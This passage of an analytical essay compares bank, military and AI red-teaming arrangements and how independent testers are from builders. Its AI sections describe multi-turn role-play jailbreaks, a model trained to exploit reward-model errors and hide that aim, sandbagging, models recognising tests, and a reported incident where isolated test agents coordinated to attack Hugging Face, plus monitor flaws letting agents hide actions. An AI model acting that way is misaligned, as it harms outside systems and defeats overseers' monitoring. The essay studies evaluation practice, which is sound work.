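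The European Commission strongly encourages, but does not require, authorities to keep test managers from supervising a bank while they are testing it, to protect confidentiality and encourage the bank to learn from the test. It makes an exception for authorities that lack staff or expertise. The UK openly links testing to supervision, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the equivalent British test as part of the regulators' "supervisory toolkit".

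A bank that expects its supervisor to hold the results against it has a reason to propose an easy scope, but a supervisor who never sees the results can't press for repairs. The EU rules try to avoid both problems by keeping supervisors and test managers apart during the test. Afterwards, the supervisor receives the remediation plan and the test managers help to interpret the findings. But the bank knows from the start that this will happen, so the separation probably reduces its incentive to propose an easy scope by less than it seems to.

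### When secrecy fails partway through

If the bank's analysts discover the testers in the third week and start to dismantle the attack, the control team has several options before it tells them that the attack is a test. The ECB suggests a cover story, such as a routine local penetration test, or a pause until the alarm dies down. It warns that testers often return from a pause with the same methods that gave them away. The control team can also reveal only the scenario that the analysts have detected and continue the others in secret.

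The bank may switch to what the rules call limited purple teaming, in which the testers and analysts cooperate so that the test can continue. The European Commission allows this only as a last resort, in exceptional circumstances that threaten the bank's data, assets or critical services, or other firms. The control team has to propose the switch, and the authority has to approve it beforehand, in practice through the test manager.

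The ECB gives three examples of when a bank might need it. A real intruder may attack during the test, so the analysts have to know which activity is harmless. The analysts may be about to disconnect a critical system to contain a simulated attack that would do no damage. Or they may already have called the police.

One form of limited purple teaming is "catch-and-release", which the ECB recommends when analysts keep detecting the testers near the end of a test. The analysts learn that a test is under way, though not necessarily what kind or which scenarios it includes. When they find something suspicious within agreed limits, they report it to the testers over a dedicated channel. If the testers confirm it is theirs, the analysts release the computer or account they had blocked, and the attack continues. The teams can instead let the analysts shut the computer down or begin a forensic investigation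 if they want to test that part of the response.

In a "war game", the analysts know more because they are told what the testers are trying to reach. This can keep a test useful when the analysts discover it very early, but the result is even weaker evidence of how they perform on an ordinary day.

Catch-and-release usually begins after the analysts have detected the attack. Their detections up to that point are good evidence of how they normally work, but later detections come from people who are already looking for an attack, so the report should count them separately. The later stages are still worth running, because a bank that stopped at the first detection would learn nothing about its inner defences, which a more skilful intruder might reach unseen.

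Under the regulation, time spent in limited purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum for the attack phase, so a test that the analysts discovered after two weeks could continue openly for ten more and still be long enough. The bank's summary has to mention the joint work and the conditions under which it took place. The attestation, a certificate that helps authorities in other countries to recognise the test, only has to give the total length of the attack phase. Those authorities should also receive the summary, which they need to read to find out whether part of the attack was carried out openly.

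### Industry objections to compulsory joint work

FIA (2024), a trade association for the derivatives industry, objected to "enforced purple teaming" when the European authorities consulted on a draft of the regulation. It argued that TIBER-EU had only encouraged joint exercises and that the underlying law did not require them. It said that firms with strong defences would gain nothing from an exercise after an attack that had found few or no vulnerabilities, and proposed letting such firms ask the authority for a waiver.

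The final regulation contains no waiver for the closing exercise, and the ECB's 2025 guidance treats it as a fixed part of every test. The Commission's stated reason is that the exercise maximises learning.

A better reason to reject FIA's proposal is that a covert team follows only a few paths, so an attack that finds little does not show that the bank is secure. A joint exercise can try some of the other paths, which makes it most useful when the covert test has found little. The waiver would also reward a bank for a short list of findings by sparing it further work. FIA's argument is in the interest of its members, who would bear the cost of these exercises.

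FIA made a stronger point when it complained that an exercise without agreed objectives is unlikely to be useful. Under the final rules, the analysts and testers choose the topics after the attack, based on what the testers found and what they could not reach.

FIA also called the 12-week minimum arbitrary and asked that tests be allowed to end once the testers had met their objectives. It argued that some tests need less time than others, so a fixed minimum could prolong them unnecessarily, and that longer tests are harder to keep secret. For example, if the analysts had a 3 per cent chance of discovering the test each week, they would discover about 31 per cent of 12-week tests but only 17 per cent of six-week ones. The Commission kept the minimum, which it bases on experience with TIBER-EU, because testers need time to complete every stage of an attack. Letting banks stop early would keep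 more tests secret, but it would also leave testers less time for slow methods of attack.

FIA also asked to delete the requirement that banks explain why they have left any critical function out of the test, saying the explanations would be repetitive. It argued that a narrow, deep test is more useful than a broad, shallow one. That may be true, but a narrow test is also easier to steer towards well-defended systems, and the list of omissions lets the authority see whether this has happened. The final regulation keeps the requirement.

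The authorities did make some concessions on approvals. FIA counted ten points where the draft required the authority's consent, and said that waiting for consent had often delayed earlier tests. In the final text, the test managers, who follow the attack from week to week, can approve extra help for the testers and decide how to continue if the attack is detected.

### The Pentagon's reverse order

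The Pentagon's guidebook of February 2025 puts the cooperative assessment first. Testers work openly with the people responsible for a military system to find as many weaknesses as they can, and those people then have time to fix them. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team attacks as an enemy would, using the results of the first assessment as its reconnaissance.

If a bank followed this order, its testers would first work with the analysts to map all five routes from the clerk's computer to the payment system. The bank might close three of them over the next few months. The red team would then try the two open routes and look for ways round the three repairs. It would need little time to explore the network, and its attack would test the repairs against people trying to defeat them, which rerunning the original steps cannot do.

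The reconnaissance makes the second test harder for the defenders because the attackers start with knowledge that a real enemy might need months or years to gather. That is a reasonable assumption for a weapon that a hostile state will study closely, though it makes the system look weaker than it would against a casual intruder. But the reconnaissance also makes the test easier for the defenders, because it omits any weakness that the cooperative assessment missed and gives the attackers less reason to search beyond the promising routes it lists. Few new findings would therefore be weak evidence that few weaknesses remain, as when a second firm reads the first firm's report.

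The first assessment also helps the defenders if the same people take part in both, because they have had months to think about the weaknesses the attackers will try. The distortion is smaller if the first assessment involves mainly the engineers who built the system and the second involves the troops who use and defend it.

This depends on someone making repairs between the two tests. Otherwise the red team will spend the adversarial assessment proving weaknesses that are already known. That is a real risk, because the Defense Department's own auditor reported unrepaired weaknesses in 2020.

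The Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees such tests, has also become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The smaller office will probably have less time to check whether each programme has left enough room for repairs and whether the second attack is realistic.

### SILENTSHIELD

The US government also runs tests in the European order. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has legal authority to look for weaknesses in other federal agencies' systems with or without their permission. In its SILENTSHIELD programme, a red team attacks an agency without notice, then works with the agency's defenders. One such test, at a large civilian agency in 2023, lasted about eight months. The covert attack took five months and the collaboration took three.

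The testers got into one part of the network through a web server that the agency had failed to update. They got into another by sending phishing emails to staff. There they found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in an open folder. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts and had not been changed for more than eight years. These gave them control of the agency's Windows network and, eventually, a way into other government organisations.

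The team then switched to a wider range of tools, some typical of less skilful intruders, to see what would get the defenders' attention. One tool malfunctioned and sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. Five months in, the agency did not appear to be investigating, so the team told the agency's security centre about the attack.

CISA says that the defenders never detected the team during the covert phase, but by its own account the defenders' security software caught and isolated several of the team's tools, including the one in the original email. Staff did not always read those alerts, and system administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity without telling the security centre. Whether the defenders detected the team therefore depends on the definition, since they would have earned some credit for alerts but none for effective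 responses. Most of the failure was in what people did with the information, and a combined exercise might have missed this because everyone would have been watching the same screen.

During the covert phase, the team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the outdated web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to update it. During roughly that time, someone published a program for exploiting the flaw. Secrecy does not explain the delay, since the agency staff who knew about the test had been warned.

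When the collaboration began, CISA withheld the names of the computers, files and internet addresses it had used, so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of finding them. Few combined exercises do this. In effect, the traces of the first five months became a held-out test. If a new detection rule found traces that nobody had pointed out, it was detecting a type of behaviour rather than matching items on a list.

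This was clearly needed, because the rules the defenders had written to catch one of the team's tools found several similar files but nothing from the six other remote-control systems the team was using. Their defence had also adapted to catching the agency's internal red team, which relied on particular methods, and a new attacker with different methods avoided nearly all their detections.

The joint phase also uncovered the causes of failures that the attack could only reveal. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. Its defenders did not monitor one common channel for smuggling out data because they thought their parent organisation did. Several firewalls had been switched off by mistake or set up wrongly. The agency later removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, because it did not need them.

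The evidence of improvement is weaker. CISA reports "measurable improvements in response times" and says the new rules uncovered methods the defenders had not known about, but it publishes no figures. The team that proposed the new detections also evaluated the assessed agency's progress, which creates a self-review threat, and the agency helped prepare the public report. CISA describes no later attack by a different team, so the test gives much clearer evidence of how the agency performed before it had help than afterwards.

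### What each order can measure

Suppose a bank's analysts notice four of an intruder's ten moves on an ordinary day, and joint work and repairs would raise this to seven. If the bank runs the covert test first, it learns that its analysts notice four, but if it stops after the combined exercise, it never learns that they could notice seven. A bank that starts with the cooperative test learns that its analysts can notice seven, but it can't tell whether the repairs made any difference, because they might have noticed seven all along.

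| | Covert, then joint | Joint, then adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | European bank tests, SILENTSHIELD | The Pentagon's two assessments |
| Defenders before any help | Measured | Not measured |
| Breadth of the first search | Narrow, because the testers must stay hidden | Wide |
| Repairs after the first test | Tested only if the bank adds a retest | Tested by attackers who know about them |
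| Main gap | How well the repaired system works | How much the first test and repairs achieved |

The purpose of the test determines which gap matters more. A military commander about to receive a new system needs to know how it performs after the repairs and has little use for a score from before them. A bank has been running its network for years, and its directors need to know whether its analysts would notice an intruder now. If the analysts had a joint exercise first, nobody could later measure how well they would have detected an intruder without it.

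Neither order shows that few weaknesses remain. The cooperative assessment comes closer because its testers can search widely, but they depend on what the owners know and choose to mention. The ECB calls its own tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

The European rules do not require an independent retest after the combined exercise. The bank has to submit a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the people responsible for the repair and an expected completion date. The authority then approves the plan and issues the attestation, which ends the test. The supervisor may follow up, but the rules do not require it to have the repaired systems attacked again. The next full test normally comes about three years later and may cover different functions.

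A bank could get both measurements by adding a second covert test after the repairs. Ideally, another firm would run it, mixing variations of the original attacks with new ones of similar difficulty. If the analysts did better only against the variations, the bank would know it had fitted its repairs to the first test. The timing would need thought, since FIA points out that serious repairs can take more than a year.

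A full second test at every bank would be expensive. Supervisors could borrow from the Gujarat experiment and check a random fifth of the repairs that banks report as complete, without warning the analysts. These checks would be much smaller than a 12-week attack, and every bank would have a reason to make its repairs properly because it could not know which ones would be tested.

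## How do AI developers separate testing a model from building it?

An AI developer can keep a copy of its model from before a combined exercise, which a bank cannot do with its analysts. The developer can then run the same attacks on the versions from before and after a repair, as often as it likes and at little cost. The order of covert and joint testing therefore matters less, because the developer can still test the unrepaired model after months of joint work.

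Secrecy also works differently because the people who train a model and build its safeguards do most of their work before an attack begins, so knowing the date of a test makes little difference. Keeping the test's contents from them matters much more, since they often repair a model by training it further and the testers' attacks can become training material. The model may then learn to refuse the requests in the test without becoming safer in general.

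Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's account of making a family of small language models safer, reports results from a public test that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful requests but also 26.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79 per cent of the harmful requests and 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones. A developer that trains a model to refuse one kind of request therefore has to repeat its other tests too.

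A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card (the summary that a developer publishes with a model), reports that the model could tell when it was in a testing environment but could not get round the restrictions there. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it normally behaves, as a score from bank analysts who were warned would. Hiding the test from the developers would not correct this.

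### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft's AI Red Team and its model builders took turns working on Phi-3. The builders assembled examples of safe answers, trained the models on them and used automated benchmarks to choose the most promising versions. The red team then attacked those versions and reported the weaknesses, and the builders used the reports to make new training examples. Microsoft repeated this "break-fix" cycle several times.

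According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, the red team operated independently of the builders and took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard. These did not necessarily match the categories in the builders' training examples, so the red team was not limited to the harms the builders had trained the model against. The red team played two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other disguised the request with simple codes or well-known jailbreaks, or led up to it gradually over a conversation. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and the red team checked the scores by hand. However, the builders learned more about the red team's methods in every round.

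Microsoft then ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models from before and after several rounds of testing and repair. On average, the later models produced 75 per cent less harmful content. Because the builders had designed training examples around the red team's reports, this is good evidence that the repairs worked against the kinds of attack reported, but much weaker evidence about other attacks.

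The red team could have separated the two effects by withholding a random half of its prompts from the builders. If harmful answers had then fallen by 75 per cent on the disclosed half and by 50 per cent on the withheld half, the builders would have known that much of the improvement, but not all, extended beyond the examples they had seen. The withheld prompts would still have come from the same testers, so they could not have shown how the models would respond to a new style of attack.

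In 2024 the red team found one such style when it tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor trained to work in several languages. The model typically refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried. The earlier cycle had included some attacks over several turns, but that practice did not protect the model from this version.

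Microsoft used the same red team on Phi-4, a later model. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the team spent two weeks testing it and found several risky behaviours, which the builders addressed with further safety training. The team also used a program to find strings of characters that could make Phi-3-medium give harmful answers, but these strings did not work on Phi-4. That result is weak evidence that Phi-4 would resist attacks designed for it. Nasr and colleagues found that many defences that had stopped older attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

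Microsoft's red team, which the company calls independent, is separate from the builders, but Microsoft employs the testers and publishes their results. Under the IEEE's classification, the team is closest to the internal form, in which the developer's own staff check software that colleagues wrote.

### Google DeepMind's withheld prompts

Google DeepMind describes a stricter limit on what testers tell developers. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) distinguishes the tests that developers run throughout training from "assurance evaluations", which people outside the model development team conduct to inform release decisions. The assurance team gives the developers its high-level findings but withholds the prompts, so that the developers cannot fit the model to them.

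Suppose the assurance team finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice in reply to four of 200 prompts. The team tells the developers only that medical advice is a weak area. The developers have to write their own prompts to reproduce the fault, then train the model on those. If the model now does better on the assurance team's prompts, the repair has worked on questions that the developers never saw. This process is slower, because the developers must rediscover a fault that their colleagues could have shown them in a minute. It also protects the test less over time, since the developers learn something about the test from even a general finding.

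This arrangement gives the company better evidence than it gives the public. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind published figures from the developers' automated tests, showing how far each score had moved since an earlier model. It reported the results of the more independent assurance tests only in words, as "similar or improved" performance on content safety and as meeting the company's thresholds for child safety.

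Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) shows the same difficulty. On an automated test of safety in several languages, the model scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. The company reviewed flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Specialist red teams outside the development group found similar or better safety than before, but the card gives no figures from them comparable with the automated result.

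It is also unclear how far Google DeepMind still withholds its prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published three months after the Deep Think card, mentions neither assurance evaluations nor withheld prompts. It describes red teams outside the development team that pass on high-level findings, and the 2026 cards for the Flash models use the same words. The company may have shortened its description without changing its practice. In undated guidance for outside software developers, Google still describes assurance evaluations by a separate group, with strictly managed test data and only high-level feedback.

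A newer experiment relies less on trusting the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which outside organisations ran confidential prompts on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Contracts and promises not to keep records had previously protected outsiders' prompts. The pilot adds cryptographic evidence, although the sealed environment is itself a Google Cloud service. The pilot also protects only the contents of the test, so Google could still influence the result by choosing which model to submit.

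### Who can hold back a release?

A developer that separates testers from builders must still decide who acts on the findings. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. The council had also reviewed early safety assessments and given the developers guidance. This creates a mild self-review threat, since council members might be slow to reject a model that had followed their advice.

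Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers risks of severe harm, applies stricter rules to models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Google may release such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The framework's chapter on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not identify that function, so outsiders cannot tell how separate it is from the people building the model. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, so it matters more who makes the decision.

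The tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash show how much room there is for judgement. Experts tried to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Some obtained accurate, actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the warning level but not the critical one, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

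That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on how the company interpreted the results. The experts' successes demonstrate weaknesses, whoever employed them. It is harder to judge whether the model would significantly help someone less skilled. That judgement depends on which attackers one imagines and how hard the experts tried, so a company with a product ready to launch is poorly placed to make it alone.

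Google also decides when a new version needs a full assessment. It did not repeat one for Gemini 3.8 Flash because it found no meaningful new capabilities or material increase in performance in the relevant areas since 3.7 Flash. Repeating every test for every small update would be wasteful, but skipping a test affects what testers can find. A bank that leaves a payment system out of a test has to explain the omission to an outside authority.

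OpenAI uses both outside and in-house testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of external red teams to the 2022 release of its image generator DALL-E 2. It quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines AI red teaming as work often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". OpenAI also tests models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

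In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also left the final decision inside each company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, had an internal Safety Advisory Group review evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, and provided for comments from internal and external experts. Under both policies, testers could give reasons to delay a release but could not order a delay.

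Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These figures show that review is routine at Microsoft, but a count of the launches delayed or changed by reviews would be better evidence of the reviewers' influence.

### Blind auditing games

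Some researchers build the separation into an experiment. In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden property, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. The researchers usually call the first team the red team and the second the blue team, but "auditors" is a clearer name for the second team because it does the testing.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some of its training documents described invented errors of this kind, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and further training taught it to conceal its aim.

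Four teams of auditors had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its hidden aim or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also be due to less skill or bad luck. The other teams had unusually direct clues, because the training data included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might contain no such clues. The auditors also had good reason to expect a problem, whereas an auditor checking an ordinary model before release does not know whether there is one.

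*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) addresses that last problem by mixing altered models with normal ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran this game to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Researchers trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and one team of auditors tried to identify which ones did.

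The auditors could not reliably tell the altered models from the normal ones. They could not identify an altered model from its answers when it convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been altered.

This failure is more informative than a low count of faults in an ordinary audit, because the organisers knew the right answers. But it comes from only one team and five models. Auditors who tossed a coin for each model would label all five correctly about 3 per cent of the time, so even a perfect score would have left some doubt. The same auditors could not repeat the exercise to get a better estimate, because they would no longer be blind once they had learned the answers.

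### How independent are these arrangements?

The arrangements differ most in informational independence, which a developer can increase without giving up control of the test.

| Arrangement | Organisational independence | Informational independence | Statistical independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's break-fix cycle | Partial: a separate team with the same employer | Falls as the builders learn from each round | Unknown |
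| Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations | Partial: a separate team with the same employer | High if the prompts stay secret | Unknown |
| Google's double-blind pilot | Partial: outsiders supply the prompts, but Google submits the model | High, with cryptographic protection | Unknown |
| OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red | Low: one company builds the attacker and the defender | Partial: new tasks, but a familiar attacker | Low |
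| Anthropic's auditing game | Low: the company organised the game | High: the auditors did not know the aim | Limited: three teams had the same training data |
| The UK sandbagging game | High: no AI developer ran it | High: the auditors did not know which models were altered | Unknown: only one team took part |

Much of this comes from the companies' own accounts. Microsoft says that its red team worked separately and that harmful content fell by 75 per cent, and Google DeepMind says that its developers never saw the assurance prompts. These statements may all be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them as a banking authority can check a test that its own managers have followed every week.

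Statistical independence is the least understood of the three. A developer could estimate it from the overlap between two teams' findings. This would be easier for a developer than for a bank, because each team can attack an identical copy of the model and the search does not have to stop for repairs.

A developer could also use the auditing game to check its own testers, much as a bank can by planting weaknesses. Before a release, it could train a copy of the model to have a harmful flaw and mix that copy in with the genuine versions it sends the testers. It would need strict controls to avoid releasing the altered copy, and a new flaw each time. The people choosing the flaw should come from outside the red team, or the testers might find it only because they would have thought of it themselves.

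## What do outside evaluators gain and lose by working inside an AI developer?

The public mostly has to take an AI developer's word for how it tests its own models. Outside evaluators can check some of what the developer says, and more if it gives them access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff. But they then depend on the developer, which can withdraw that access and often has a say in what they publish.

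### Joint testing with the US and UK governments

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies took part voluntarily and gave the testers help that no real attacker would get.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and in GPT-5 in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts and switched off selected safeguards so that the testers could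 examine parts of the system separately.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers also received models with protection ranging from none to full, along with the design documents and a record of known vulnerabilities. They could see the classifiers' scores while they worked, so they knew at once whether a change had brought an attack closer to success.

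As in a combined exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic passed findings to their engineers during the tests. The UK institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. Anthropic kept channels open for daily communication with the institutes during critical phases.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products and policy enforcement and by training some classifiers further. At Anthropic, the government testers found an attack that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one attack. This kind of repair is the most likely to stop attacks the testers never tried, though Anthropic gives no figures for how well it worked.

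Only one of the repairs has a published turnaround time. In July 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit the vulnerabilities, but after further analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

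That is much faster than the US agency in the SILENTSHIELD test, which took more than two weeks to update a single server. But joint work may not explain the difference. OpenAI could change its own product centrally, and CAISI was attacking a version that customers already used, so an outsider who reported the same flaw might have got an equally quick repair. Close access probably helped CAISI find the flaw more than it sped up the repair, since its team had studied an early version and understood how the parts fitted together.

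### Who checked the repairs?

The UK institute retested safeguards that it had helped to improve. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a successful attack on the whole system required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

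This is better evidence than a rerun of old attacks. The testers understood the system better each week, which should have made their work easier, but they found it harder. They also had information that a real attacker would lack. But they may have used up their best ideas, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring partly by measuring it against attacks the institute had already found. A new team could have distinguished between these explanations. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, but neither company says that a separate team retested the repairs.

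Each institute could have tested repairs that the other had helped make. For example, if the UK institute had helped with a repair, CAISI could have attacked the new version without reading the UK reports. The institutes would have had to keep their work separate, but NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the research and evaluations as completed in partnership with the UK institute (NIST, 2025).

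Anthropic's record of known vulnerabilities saves testers from rediscovering old problems, but it also guides where they look. If they find little that is new, that may be because they looked mainly where Anthropic already had. A bank's second testing firm has the same problem if it reads the first firm's report before testing.

The government testers did not depend on the companies for money, but they left the companies to publish the details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had in-depth access and, like NIST, refers readers to the companies' accounts for the rest. The two companies are candid about several failures, but they chose which ones to describe, and neither says how many weaknesses remained unrepaired.

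### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and the team was two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

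The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had managed to communicate and coordinate the attack. No outsider could have established this without OpenAI's records.

METR published 91 pages, including details that embarrassed OpenAI, so its investigators evidently had some freedom to report what they saw. OpenAI had more control over what they could examine. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period in less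 depth. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of only one week and must rely mainly on OpenAI for the rest of the two months.

That limit does little harm to the evidence that the agents coordinated, because that weakness was demonstrated. It matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether the agents did anything else. Similarly, if a bank let its testers examine only the payment system, publishing everything they wrote would not show whether its other systems were secure.

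The visit was too short for the investigators to read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their warning that they had noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

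IEEE tells people who check software to test any tool they share with the developers, and here the shared tool was also among the systems under investigation. Investigators could estimate its error rate by reading a random sample of records by hand, or by giving the sample to another company's model. The second check would require OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its records, which it might well refuse to do.

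### The same evaluators under stricter terms

METR and Redwood also piloted embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Agents could have exploited one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

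OpenAI does not sell this monitoring system, so testers who can only use its public products would have had little chance of finding the flaws. Similarly, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. They could have done so without reviewing their own work, provided that OpenAI had designed the patches alone. A second short visit might have been enough.

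The evaluators gave OpenAI a full 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers cannot know whether anything is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

The pilot overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, and the same two organisations supplied the researchers for both. One project produced 91 public pages and the other a summary, so the terms evaluators agree before they arrive can matter more than their willingness to be frank.

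### Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says they will have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are to check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how finished models behave. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

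The work with METR began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says the team has six people with company computers and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks about the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to the article, Anthropic will still generally try to share such details when they are important enough.

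Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, but with redactions that they can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly what employees can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

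At the first level, Anthropic can block an unwelcome report. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under these terms. Even if its review is scrupulous, readers who see only approved reviews cannot tell how many Anthropic blocked. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but SecureBio now has something to gain from Anthropic's approval.

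At the third level, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those of the OpenAI pilot, and were hard to obtain. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

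Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its supervisor. According to Clubic, Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. METR's position is closer to IEEE's integrated form, in which an outside organisation works beside the developers.

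### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

METR has more control over its budget than most auditors do. It is funded by donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for this work. It does accept access and tokens (free use of AI models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic says evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. METR clearly meets the financial condition but meets the operational one less clearly, because a developer that withdrew its tokens could slow down METR's other work too.

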